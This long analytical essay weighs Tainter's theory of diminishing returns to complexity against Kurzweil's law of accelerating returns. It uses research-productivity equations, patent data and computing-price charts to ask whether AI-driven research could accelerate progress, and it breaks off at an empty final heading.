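# Diminishing or accelerating returns in artificial intelligence and computing, and the evidence that would decide

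## What diminishing and accelerating returns mean, and how to measure them

Diminishing returns and accelerating returns are rival accounts of what happens to progress as people put more money, labour and machinery into it. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argues in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, taken from his 1988 book, that societies solve problems by adding complexity (more specialised roles, rules and layers of administration) and that each addition eventually yields less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress speeds up. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a hard test of both claims because companies spend steeply rising sums on it, its systems improve quickly, and those systems now do part of the research that improves them. Which account fits computing and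 AI better depends partly on the facts and partly on what "returns" means, since Tainter and Kurzweil use the word for different quantities.

### Growth, marginal return and feedback

The simplest of these quantities is growth over time, which compares this year's output with last year's, regardless of the inputs used. Kurzweil means this when he writes that the returns of an evolutionary process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, increase exponentially. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, such as by doubling every year. Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that the growth rate of computer speed per dollar has itself been rising.

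Marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of an input, and Tainter uses the term in this sense. Suppose ten clerks settle 100 disputes a year and an eleventh brings the total to 105. The marginal return on the eleventh clerk is 5 disputes, but the average return falls only from 10 disputes per clerk to about 9.5. Averages fall later than marginal returns, so a society that tracks only averages will notice the decline late.

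Feedback is the effect of past output on the next round of progress. It is the mechanism in Kurzweil's argument, in which the more capable methods from one stage are used to create the next. To isolate feedback, researchers have to hold the inputs fixed and see whether a better starting technology makes the next improvement larger or smaller.

Growth can accelerate while the marginal return falls. Suppose a laboratory's output, on some index, equals the square root of its annual budget in millions of dollars, so that quadrupling the budget only doubles the output. If the budget grows fourfold in the first year, sixteenfold in the second and sixty-fourfold in the third, output grows twofold, fourfold and eightfold in those years, even though each added dollar yields less than the one before.

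| Year | Budget ($ million) | Output | Growth of output over the year | Extra output per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2-fold | 0.33 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 4-fold | 0.10 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 64 | 8-fold | 0.014 |

Output in this example grows only because the budget grows. There is no feedback, although a plot of the output column would look like growth that feeds on itself. By the third year, an extra million dollars buys about 4% of what it bought in the first.

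Kurzweil writes that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, and he gives these resources as the reason the growth rate itself grows. Output can therefore accelerate while the marginal return falls, so Kurzweil's charts and Tainter's account can both hold. The two accounts differ on whether feedback is strong enough to keep progress going once the outside inputs stop growing.

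### What goes into an AI system and what comes out

The same distinction between inputs and outputs applies to AI terms. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, developers feed it text and adjust the values so that it predicts the next piece of text better. The result is a base model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

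Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an input that developers get by buying chips and electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that it has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010 in notable frontier training runs. A steep chart of training compute therefore shows only that this input is growing quickly.

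Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Efficiency is an output of research into better training methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it grows roughly threefold a year. They multiply this by the growth in training compute to get the growth in "effective" training compute, which has been more than tenfold a year. Data over a longer period show a similar rate of efficiency growth. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

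Researchers also use compute outside the final training run, for experiments and for inference, which means running a finished model to do work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, insists on distinguishing these two uses, because a shortage of chips for experiments could hold back research even with plenty of chips to run AI researchers.

### The research equation

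Economists have a standard formula that connects research effort to technological progress, and it separates feedback from effort. It goes back to the economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time predicted "scale effects": an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and go on growing faster. Jones argued that the history of the industrial economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. In its simplest form it reads:

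improvement in A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the algorithmic efficiency of AI training. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. Whether returns diminish or accelerate depends on the two exponents.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to research effort at a given time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the improvement this year. If λ is 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as much. Economists say researchers are "stepping on toes" when several teams chase the same idea and all but one waste part of their work.

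The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. With β at 0, a technology twice as good improves by twice as much each year, so the percentage gain stays the same. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, obtain this older model as a special case of the equation by setting β to 0 and λ to 1. With β at 1, the next improvement is the same size however good the technology already is. With β at 2, a technology twice as good improves by only half as much, because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

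Suppose λ and β both equal 1, and a research force of constant size adds one unit to A each year. A then goes 1, 2, 3, 4, and its growth rate falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. After 99 years, A is 100 and the growth rate is 1%. The equation sets no upper limit on A, so diminishing returns in this sense slow a technology's growth without ever stopping it.

The equation also shows that the two parts of Kurzweil's claim require different conditions. A better technology makes the next improvement larger whenever β is below 1. But with a fixed number of human researchers, growth speeds up only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find, in percentage terms, as people find more of them. If β is 0.5, for example, doubling A raises the next year's improvement by about 41%. The improvement would have to double to keep the growth rate constant, so the growth rate falls by about 29%.

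Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, says he has gone back and forth between writing the exponent on A as 1 − β and as φ (phi). The two are mathematically equivalent, but the choice affects how the same finding sounds. A φ of 0.5 suggests that researchers build on earlier work, while the equivalent β of 0.5 suggests that ideas are running out.

### Steady growth and the return to research

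Neither exponent is easy to observe by itself. Their ratio is easier, provided that the technology has been growing at a steady rate. Dividing the equation by A turns the yearly improvement into a growth rate, g_A:

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Logarithms turn the products into sums:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ × ln R − β × ln A

The next step is to see how each term changes over time. The constant drops out, and the change in the logarithm of a quantity is its growth rate, so that:

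change in ln g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Under steady growth g_A does not change, the left-hand side is zero, and λ × g_R must equal β × g_A. Rearranged:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Both are continuous growth rates, so a ninefold rise counts as exactly twice a threefold one. For algorithmic efficiency to triple every year, research effort has to grow ninefold a year if r is 0.5, threefold if r is 1, and about 1.7-fold if r is 2. Over five years, efficiency rises 243-fold in every case, while effort rises about 59,000-fold at an r of 0.5 and less than 16-fold at an r of 2.

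Jones's 2021 paper shows that on a steady path A rises in proportion to R^r, so Tainter's question becomes whether r is below 1. If it is, each extra unit of effort adds less to A than the unit before, and if r is above 1, each adds more. Ideas can get harder to find (β is positive) while the marginal return on research still rises (r is above 1), as long as β is smaller than λ. Evidence that each improvement takes more research than the last therefore does not settle Tainter's question.

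Whether returns are diminishing or accelerating also depends on the unit used to measure progress. If a technology has an r of 2 and its users value every doubling of efficiency equally, each doubling of research effort brings them two more doublings of efficiency. But each doubling of effort costs twice as much as the previous one, so the benefit per extra dollar falls. The same data therefore show rising returns when progress is measured in efficiency and falling returns when it is measured in doublings of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of A that should eventually grow exponentially when the inputs do. This makes the equation usable, but it does not make A a measure of what society gains, which is what Tainter cares about.

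### When AI does the research

In Jones's model, researchers come from the population, and better technology does not produce more of them. AI research may differ, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips do twice as much research work.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through the extreme case, in which AI does all of the research. A now stands for the amount of research work that one unit of compute can perform, and research effort equals A times the stock of compute. If that stock stays fixed, R rises in exact proportion to A. Putting this into the equation for the growth rate gives:

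g_A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines whether the growth rate falls, stays constant or rises. If λ is smaller than β, so that r is below 1, each advance in A lowers the growth rate. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant for as long as the equation holds. If λ is larger, so that r exceeds 1, each advance raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates without outside help. The table shows one technology under each of the three regimes. In each case it starts at 1 with a growth rate of 100% a year, and λ is 1.

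| Years from the start | Fading: r = 0.5 (β = 2) | Steady: r = 1 (β = 1) | Accelerating: r = 2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 400 |

At two years the last column reaches infinity. No real technology does that, so the formula must stop holding before then. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish two terms. An "intelligence explosion" is the mathematical extreme, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means only that AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Even that may be temporary, since the exponents may not stay constant. Some kinds of improvement have a low limit. For example, code that already gets half of the possible work out of a chip can at most double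 its efficiency.

In the first half-year of the table, the three technologies stand at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8. Ordinary measurement error could hide differences this small, so a chart of early data may not show which regime a technology is in.

The threshold of 1 for r applies only in the extreme case, where research effort rises in proportion to A. In general, r multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in A must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate on its own. If that rise is only 0.5%, perhaps because people still do much of the work, r must exceed 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a contest between the growing power of AI researchers and the exhaustion of the easiest ideas. Current estimates fall close to the threshold, some above it and some below.

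Epoch AI warns that its calculation assumes thinking alone produces better software. Researchers also run experiments, which may need about as much compute as before even when other software has become more efficient. In that case, effort would rise by less than A does, and the calculation would overstate the case for acceleration. The assumption of a fixed stock of chips understates the case, because companies keep buying more.

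### What a steady exponential hides

While people do most of the research, the usual evidence about returns is steady exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. By itself, the line is very weak evidence about r because it doesn't show how fast research effort grew. A technology that triples every year produces the same line whether the effort behind it grows 1.7-fold or ninefold a year. For example, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a stable 35% a year for decades, while Jones reports that the research effort behind it rose 18-fold.

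A bend in the line is ambiguous too. According to the formula for the change in g_A, efficiency growth speeds up when it is below r times the growth rate of effort and slows down when it is above. Suppose that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, with r at 1, and that investors then start to raise effort ninefold a year. Efficiency will accelerate until it also grows ninefold a year, even though the returns to research have not changed. An acceleration is therefore evidence of stronger feedback only if it exceeds what the rise in inputs would have produced anyway.

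To measure growth in research effort, Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth rates of researchers, compute for experiments and compute for inference, weighting each by its share of spending. If a company spends a third of its research budget on people and the rest on compute, and in a year its staff doubles and its compute triples, its research effort grows about 2.6-fold. Another method is to take the growth of total spending and subtract the rise in input prices. That correction matters because wages and the price of computation move very differently, and a dollar of research budget buys a different mixture of work from one year to the next.

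Whether returns appear to be diminishing or accelerating can depend on whose effort is counted. In Erdil and colleagues' example of chess programs, the count could include only the few people who write the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster, because it starts from a smaller base. If a technology improves threefold every year while the narrow count grows ninefold and the broad count 1.7-fold, r is 0.5 using the narrow count and about 2 using the broad one.

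Outputs are also hard to measure. Analysts cannot observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from benchmarks and models. A new training method may save far more compute in a large run than in a small one, so the gain cannot be given as a single number. The link between inputs and outputs can be weak too. When Erdil and colleagues tested the productivity of the whole United States economy against a standard measure of research effort, they could not rule out that the effort had no influence.

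Even with good data, dividing one growth rate by the other can mislead, because the division is exact only under steady growth. Erdil and colleagues show how large the error can be using Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteer developers publish detailed records. They measured output by the computing time each improvement saved at a given strength of play, and effort by the number of tests the project completed per day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and effort 23%, so simple division gives an r of about 2.4, well above the threshold of 1 for accelerating returns. Fitting the full equation statistically to the same records gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold but too close to rule out a value of 1. If r is 0.83, effort growing 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, compared with the 55% observed.

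## Tainter's argument that complexity yields less and less

While the Stockfish figures describe a single chess program, Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, makes a claim about whole societies over centuries. He set out to explain why societies as different as the Western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya and the Chacoans of the American Southwest lost most of their political organisation. He defines collapse as a rapid, substantial loss of an established level of complexity. The loss must happen within a few decades, and the society must have held that level, or been moving towards it, for more than one or two generations, which rules out the short-lived Carolingian Empire.

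Tainter cites a comparison by the anthropologist Julian Steward to show how widely societies differ in complexity. Early anthropologists recorded 3,000 to 6,000 cultural elements among the native peoples of western North America, while the US forces that landed at Casablanca in the Second World War brought more than 500,000 types of artefact.

### From problems to falling returns

Tainter starts from the premise that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. People respond to failed harvests by building granaries and appointing officials to run them, and to threatening neighbours by raising an army and then setting up a tax office to fund it. Tainter thinks this holds whether rulers act for the common good or to protect their own privileges. In a later article, *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, Tainter (2011) argues that the problems come first and that solving them forces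 people to find more resources. He rejects the common view that people became complex because they had energy to spare.

Complexity requires energy because somebody has to feed the officials, soldiers and teachers who don't grow their own food. Before fossil fuels, most of that energy was human labour. As a society adds specialists and layers of control, it needs more energy per person.

Returns fall because people use the cheapest solutions first. In England, a growing population cleared the forests for fuel and farmland, then turned to coal, which was dirtier and cost more to dig and transport. Once miners exhausted the shallow seams, they had to sink deeper shafts, which flooded. Tainter sees the same pattern in medicine, where the basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000 and the remaining diseases are harder to cure. Old solutions also accumulate, because governments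 seldom abolish offices or shrink armies.

Much of this investment in complexity only restores what people had before. Tainter imagines farmers who once produced about 2,000 calories per person a day without any administration. When their soil deteriorates, they need a hierarchy to manage production and get back to 2,000. They eat no better than they once did, and they now have officials to support. The officials may still have been an excellent investment, because they prevented a famine. A society can therefore make a series of worthwhile investments and still end up with less to spare.

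### The curve and its stages

Tainter plots total benefit against complexity as a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. He gives no equation, but the curve is shaped roughly like B = 3C² − C³, where B is total benefit and C is complexity, both in arbitrary units.

| Complexity | Total benefit | Average benefit per unit of complexity | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
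| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.73 | 2 | 0.73 | −6 |

Up to a complexity of 1, each increase in complexity brings more benefit than the one before. Between 1 and 2, total benefit still rises, but more and more slowly. Tainter expects taxes and prices to rise in this stage, and people to quarrel over growth and try new ideologies. An industrial society may also spend more on research and education to look for a solution. Beyond 2, the burden of complexity damages production and total benefit falls. At 2.73, total benefit is no higher than it was at 1, though complexity has almost tripled.

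The average benefit is the same at 1 and at 2, although the marginal return has dropped from its maximum to zero.

Tainter argues that societies keep adding complexity after its benefits peak because new problems keep arriving. Hunter-gatherers can spread out when food runs short, but people in a crowded state usually cannot, so they respond with still more organisation.

Falling returns make a society vulnerable to collapse by using up its reserves, so that it can no longer absorb a drought or an invasion it would once have survived. They also give provinces, merchants and peasants a reason to withdraw their support. Tainter notes that overtaxed peasants in the later Roman and Byzantine empires offered little resistance to foreign invaders.

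### Medicine and education

Tainter supports his argument with figures for American health care. In 1930 the United States spent 3.3% of its gross national product (GNP) on health care, and life expectancy was 59.7 years. In 1982 it spent 10.5%, and life expectancy was 74.5 years. Tainter divides life expectancy by the percentage spent, which gives 18.1 years per percentage point in 1930 and 7.1 in 1982, a fall of about 61% (he puts it at over 57%).

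But this is an average return, calculated as if medicine were responsible for every year that anyone lived. The marginal return over the period was 14.8 extra years for 7.2 extra percentage points, or about 2.1 years per point. Whether that was a decline depends on how long Americans would have lived in 1930 with no health care at all. If they would have lived 45 years, the first 3.3 points added 14.7 years, or about 4.5 per point, and the return then fell by more than half. If they would have lived 53 years, the first 3.3 points added about 2.0 years each, and the return did not fall.

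Other facts support Tainter's conclusion. Better food and sanitation produced part of the 14.8-year gain in life expectancy, as he points out, and a percentage point of GNP was a much larger sum in 1982 than in 1930. But life expectancy doesn't measure how medicine affects pain and disability. His conclusion is plausible, but the index doesn't establish it.

Tainter's evidence on schooling comes closer to measuring a true marginal return. Using data collected in the Soviet Union in 1924, S. G. Strumilin found that each of the first two years of education raised a worker's production skills by an average of 14.5%. The third year added 8%, and the fourth to sixth years added 4–5% each. But these figures measure the effect of another year of school on one worker, and a country that expands its school system may do so by giving more children their first two years, which add the most.

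Tainter also argues that specialised research can never match the general research that came before it, because he credits general research with the benefits of everything later researchers derive from it. The moon landings, for example, cannot have greater benefits than the principles of geometry. This conclusion follows from how he assigns credit, so it would hold however productive research became, and it doesn't estimate what the next dollar of research will add.

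### Patents and the productivity of research

For research as a whole, Tainter relies mainly on patents. In the United States, industrial research staff outside government-financed projects grew 5.6-fold between 1930 and 1954, but corporate patents rose only 23% between the late 1930s and the late 1950s. The economist Fritz Machlup, who compiled many of the figures Tainter uses, warned that companies might be patenting fewer of their inventions, and that military research seldom leads to patents. Tainter replies that patents per scientist and engineer had been falling since 1900, long before the military research of the Second World War. He adds that patenting rose and then fell in civilian fields such as sewing machines and typewriters.

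An optimist could accept all this and still expect returns to research to increase over time, because new fields open as old ones are exhausted. Tainter himself cites the economist Walt Rostow, who argued that the marginal yield of each branch of science rises and then falls, while the yield of science as a whole keeps rising.

Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010), in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, looked at patents per inventor in newer fields. According to Gold (2021), in *The fall of the innovation empire and its possible rise*, they found that productivity was declining in solar power, wind power, biotechnology and nanotechnology, much as in older fields. They concluded that newer sectors may no longer have increasing returns to offset the diminishing returns elsewhere.

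Innovation seems to be yielding less in information technology too. Tainter's lecture slides *The Fundamental Question of Sustainability*, based on later patent work, list it with drugs, chemicals and energy as sectors where the productivity of innovation is declining. Gilbert's *The End of Invention?* describes a study by Tainter and colleagues of three million patents from the United States and abroad. Individuals and small groups commonly applied for patents in the mid-1970s, but since then the average team has grown a great deal and patents per inventor have dropped steeply.

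Patents per inventor can fall simply because teams grow. If every inventor is named on two patents a year, teams of two produce one patent per inventor, and teams of three produce two-thirds of a patent per inventor. Whether inventors have become less productive depends on whether a three-person patent contains more than a two-person one, which a count of patents doesn't measure.

Other patent measures show the opposite trend. Gold reports that domestic patent applications per American worker in science, technology, engineering and mathematics nearly doubled between 1985 and 2011, and that applications per research dollar more than doubled between 1985 and 2013. Gold attributes this surge to companies' strategy of building large portfolios that included patents of doubtful quality. That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens patent evidence on both sides. If company strategy can double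 applications per research dollar, a fall in patents per inventor is also weak evidence of diminishing returns.

Measures of value avoid some of these difficulties, and they support Tainter. The Minneapolis Fed's *When the disrupters lose their drive* describes the economist Jane Olmstead-Rumsey's analysis of 1.3 million patents held by 5,700 public companies. She valued each patent by how much it added to the company's share price. The average value fell by more than half between 1994–2003 and 2004–2017, and she suspects that inventions in computing and networking had become more incremental. Her data stop in 2017, before the current generation of AI, and share prices reflect gains to companies rather than to society. In computer chips, research productivity has fallen by 6.8% a year since 1971, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*.

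Gold accepts that research productivity has declined, but he blames the way people organise science, including excessive patenting and incentives to avoid risk, more than the difficulty of the remaining questions. If he is right, reform could reverse much of the decline. Tainter could answer that patent portfolios and grant rules are themselves forms of complexity, which people add more readily than they remove.

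### How a society gets onto a new curve

Tainter allows that a new energy source or invention can raise the marginal return again, sometimes after a delay. His main example is coal, which was at first an inferior substitute for wood. Engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of flooded coal mines, and coal and steam eventually powered an industrial economy.

Ancient states usually got more energy through conquest, which gave them other people's stored wealth and a share of their future harvests. For a time, each Roman victory paid for the next. The Romans seized the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey raised it to 340 million after conquering Syria in 63 BC.

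The returns then fell as Rome took on longer frontiers to defend and more territory to administer, and as its conquered subjects gradually gained rights that made them harder to exploit. Augustus ended the policy of expansion, and most of his successors were short of money at some point. In AD 64 Nero began adding more base metal to the silver coinage. When Trajan resumed large-scale conquest a few decades later, the plunder apparently didn't cover the cost of the campaigns.

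Tainter argues that inventions follow a similar course. He notes that doubling the efficiency of a steam engine in the twentieth century would have saved much less fuel than a 10% improvement in the eighteenth. An engine that turns 1% of its fuel's heat into work uses 100 units of heat for each unit of work, so a 10% improvement saves about 9. An engine that is 20% efficient uses 5, so doubling its efficiency saves only 2.5. But people also found new uses for better engines, on railways and in ships and factories, so the total benefit of steam could keep growing long after the saving per engine had shrunk.

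### What evidence could refute the theory

These exceptions make the theory hard to refute. A defender can explain a complex society's prosperity by saying it has found a new subsidy, and its survival by saying the fatal shock has not yet come. Tainter (2006) lists three long-term outcomes for problem-solving institutions: collapse, recovery through simplification, or survival through more complexity and more energy. Almost any history fits one of these, and Tainter adds that the outcome may take decades or centuries to appear.

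Tainter says only that returns "often" fall, and he accepts that not every trend follows the curve and that some declines can be reversed. He also says his three ancient cases can't be tested quantitatively, because none of the societies kept the necessary records. Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* (2026) mentions a review by the anthropologist Edmund Leach as an example of the criticism that the theory is too simple and too universal, but replies that such criticisms do not in themselves invalidate the thesis. That is true, but a theory gains little support from not being refuted if nobody can test it.

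Complexity is also hard to measure, so Tainter often counts administrators instead. Britain's Royal Navy had 542 capital ships and 4,366 Admiralty officials in 1914, and 114 ships and 33,574 officials in 1967. But the number of ships is a poor measure of what a navy achieves, and a warship of 1967 was a very different machine from one of 1914. Tainter's best reply is that the share of administrators also grew in several countries' private companies, where competition should limit waste. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to measure complexity directly, using the timing of 14 milestones in human history, of which AI is the latest. He concludes that complexity is near its peak, but he fits the milestones to a bell-shaped curve, which assumes an eventual decline.

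Many historians attribute collapse to invasion, drought or civil war. Tainter replies that complex societies face such shocks regularly and usually survive them, so historians still have to explain why one shock proved fatal. To test whether low marginal returns on complexity explain it, researchers would need to measure those returns before the shock and check whether societies with lower returns failed more often.

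Tainter's narrower claims are easier to test. One is that returns fall within a field while its basic technology and energy supply stay the same, which researchers can check by measuring costs and results. Another, based on patents, is that new sectors no longer make up for old ones. In his slides, he also forecasts that by the end of this century the system of innovation will look very different, if it survives in anything like its present form. He says the present system can continue only with cheap energy and with constant or increasing returns to innovation. A lasting rise in research output per unit of effort across much of the economy would therefore be strong evidence against his argument.

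Rapid progress in one technology would not be enough to refute Tainter's argument. As the essay *Long Stagnation* points out, Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, can coexist with falling returns in the economy as a whole. But Tainter's defenders also need to set a limit on what counts as temporary relief. If an invention can raise returns for two centuries and still qualify, the theory has little bearing on any decision people now face.

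### Three ways to apply the theory to AI

Tainter has commented on computing, though only in general terms. Donal's *Innovation Trough + update* quotes an interview in which Tainter was asked whether digital technology and the internet justified optimism about innovation. He called reliance on technology to find solutions a "faith-based approach to the future", because research itself reaches diminishing returns and because savings tend to disappear through the Jevons paradox, in which people often end up using more of a resource when technology uses it more efficiently.

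The theory's implications depend on whether AI is treated as an investment, a tool or a source of problems. As an investment, the AI industry is itself a complex organisation, with chip factories, power stations and highly specialised staff. If the next billion dollars improves the models less than the last billion did, the industry is following Tainter's curve, but society may still gain. English miners had to dig deeper and costlier shafts even as coal made the rest of industry more productive.

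As a tool, AI could reduce the cost of complexity in other parts of society. Tainter traces falling returns largely to the costs of administration, information processing and specialised training, and AI systems can do some of this work. A large enough saving would put society on a new curve of returns to complexity, much as coal did. The main reason for doubt is the Jevons paradox. If a tax office uses AI to halve the cost of processing a form, but then demands three times as many forms, its total processing costs rise by half. The change is worthwhile only if the extra forms bring in enough revenue or prevent enough fraud to cover the increase, so a test has to measure the results of the work as well as the cost of each task.

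AI can also create problems that need new rules, inspectors and security staff. indi.ca's *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse* makes this argument, treating AI as one more complication that makes civilisation fragile. Tainter's own examples suggest how this could happen. In an arms race, both sides spend more and neither becomes safer. In taxation, lobbyists look for loopholes, regulators close them, and the rules grow longer. If both sides in such contests buy AI, each can work faster without gaining on the other, and society pays for the systems and the people who supervise them. Such burdens alone do not show that AI lowers the return on complexity, because the same systems may solve other problems at a lower cost.

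## Kurzweil's argument that technology speeds itself up

Tainter accepts that an invention can start a new curve of returns, as coal did in England, but he doesn't expect such inventions to arrive whenever people need them. Kurzweil does, at least in technology. He published the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, expanded it in the 2001 essay, and returned to it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

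The law combines feedback, in which each technology helps build the next, with a claim about how methods replace one another. Each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the method nears its limit. People then switch to another method, and overall growth continues. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected chipmakers to exhaust the fifth by 2019 and then build circuits in three dimensions.

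Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity, and that the physical limits of matter and energy will not constrain it for a century or more. But this doesn't explain why a new method should be ready when an old one levels off. For that he relies on the historical record, and four such replacements in one industry are modest evidence, especially since computing attracts attention because it kept improving. In aviation, jet engines replaced propellers on airliners, but nothing since has made ordinary airliners much faster than those of the 1960s.

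### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale his points curve upwards instead of forming a straight line. He reports that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He summarises the data with a formula:

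calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table gives the values this formula implies. Those after 2000 are extrapolations.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

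In 1900, $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours. By 2000 it bought roughly 250 trillion times as much. Kurzweil extended this trend to forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains around 2049. These forecasts concern hardware, and he accepts that human-level ability also needs the right software. For the years from 2000 onwards, he also assumes the simpler kind of calculation that neural networks use. He takes this kind to be at least 100 times cheaper, so an ordinary chip benchmark does not test his forecasts directly.

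A later version of the chart covers more than 120 years, and its seven most recent points are all Nvidia graphics processors. These chips do many calculations in parallel, so they reach full speed only on work that programmers can divide up. Part of the recent rise may therefore reflect a change in the kind of machine on the chart.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil answered that the trend becomes clearer as he adds machines, and that nobody will find a calculator from 1901 that offers better value than a computer from 2001. That comparison shows that computing became cheaper, which few people doubt. The curve's upward bend is harder to establish, because it depends on which early machines count and how one compares a mechanical calculator with a programmable computer.

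In Edge's *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE*, Kurzweil points out that magnetic data storage, which relies on quite different physics from transistors, also doubled every year. But none of these charts shows how much research went into the improvement.

### The equations behind the law

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the law from two assumptions. W stands for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V for computing power per dollar. The first assumption is that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

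V = c₁ × W

The second is that people add to knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

increase in W per year = c₂ × V = c₁ × c₂ × W

Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, like savings at a fixed rate of interest, and the solution is an ordinary exponential:

W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t)

This gives a constant doubling time, whereas the doubling times on the chart get shorter. To reproduce that, the appendix adds the resources people spend on computation, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

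N = c₃ × e^(c₄t)

increase in W per year = c₂ × N × V = c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t) × W

Now the percentage growth rate of knowledge itself rises exponentially, which makes knowledge a double exponential:

W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

(The 2001 essay arrives at a formula whose exponent grows only with the square of time. It calls this a double exponential too, but it isn't one.)

If knowledge grows 5% a year at first and spending doubles every ten years, knowledge will be growing 10% a year after ten years, 20% after twenty and 40% after thirty. If spending then stops rising, knowledge keeps growing at 40% a year. In this model, the feedback keeps the growth rate from falling, and any increase in it comes from the extra spending.

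If W is the technology and N is the research effort in the research equation, this model has a λ of 1 and a β of 0. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* therefore assumes that ideas never get harder to find, which Tainter's followers dispute.

Much depends on this assumption. Steady growth in the technology equals λ/β times the growth of resources. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.1 and resources grow 5% a year. The technology's growth will eventually settle at 50% a year, which is very fast but still an ordinary exponential. With a β of 1, it settles at 5%. Any positive β, however small, eventually turns the double exponential into a single one unless the growth of resources speeds up.

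One could instead measure research effort by N × V, the total computing power in use. In the same equations, λ and β are then both 1, so r is 1, which is the threshold between fading and accelerating growth when machines do all the research. This measure suits automated research better, but the exponents are still assumptions.

According to the appendix, its assumptions are conservative because inventions multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better processor design that each double a computer's speed together make it four times as fast. But this multiplication applies to inventions people have already made, and the next one may still take ten times as much work to find. The appendix also considers stronger feedback, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W^a, with a above 1, and becomes infinite at a definite date. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*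 doubts that knowledge can be infinite in a world of finite matter and energy, but it does not consider values of a below 1. If a were 0.5 and W started at 1, W would reach 36 after ten years, but its growth rate would have fallen from 100% to about 17% a year.

Accelerating research spending could bend the line on the price chart upwards even if β is positive, so the good fit to the chart doesn't justify the assumption.

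### The complexity brake

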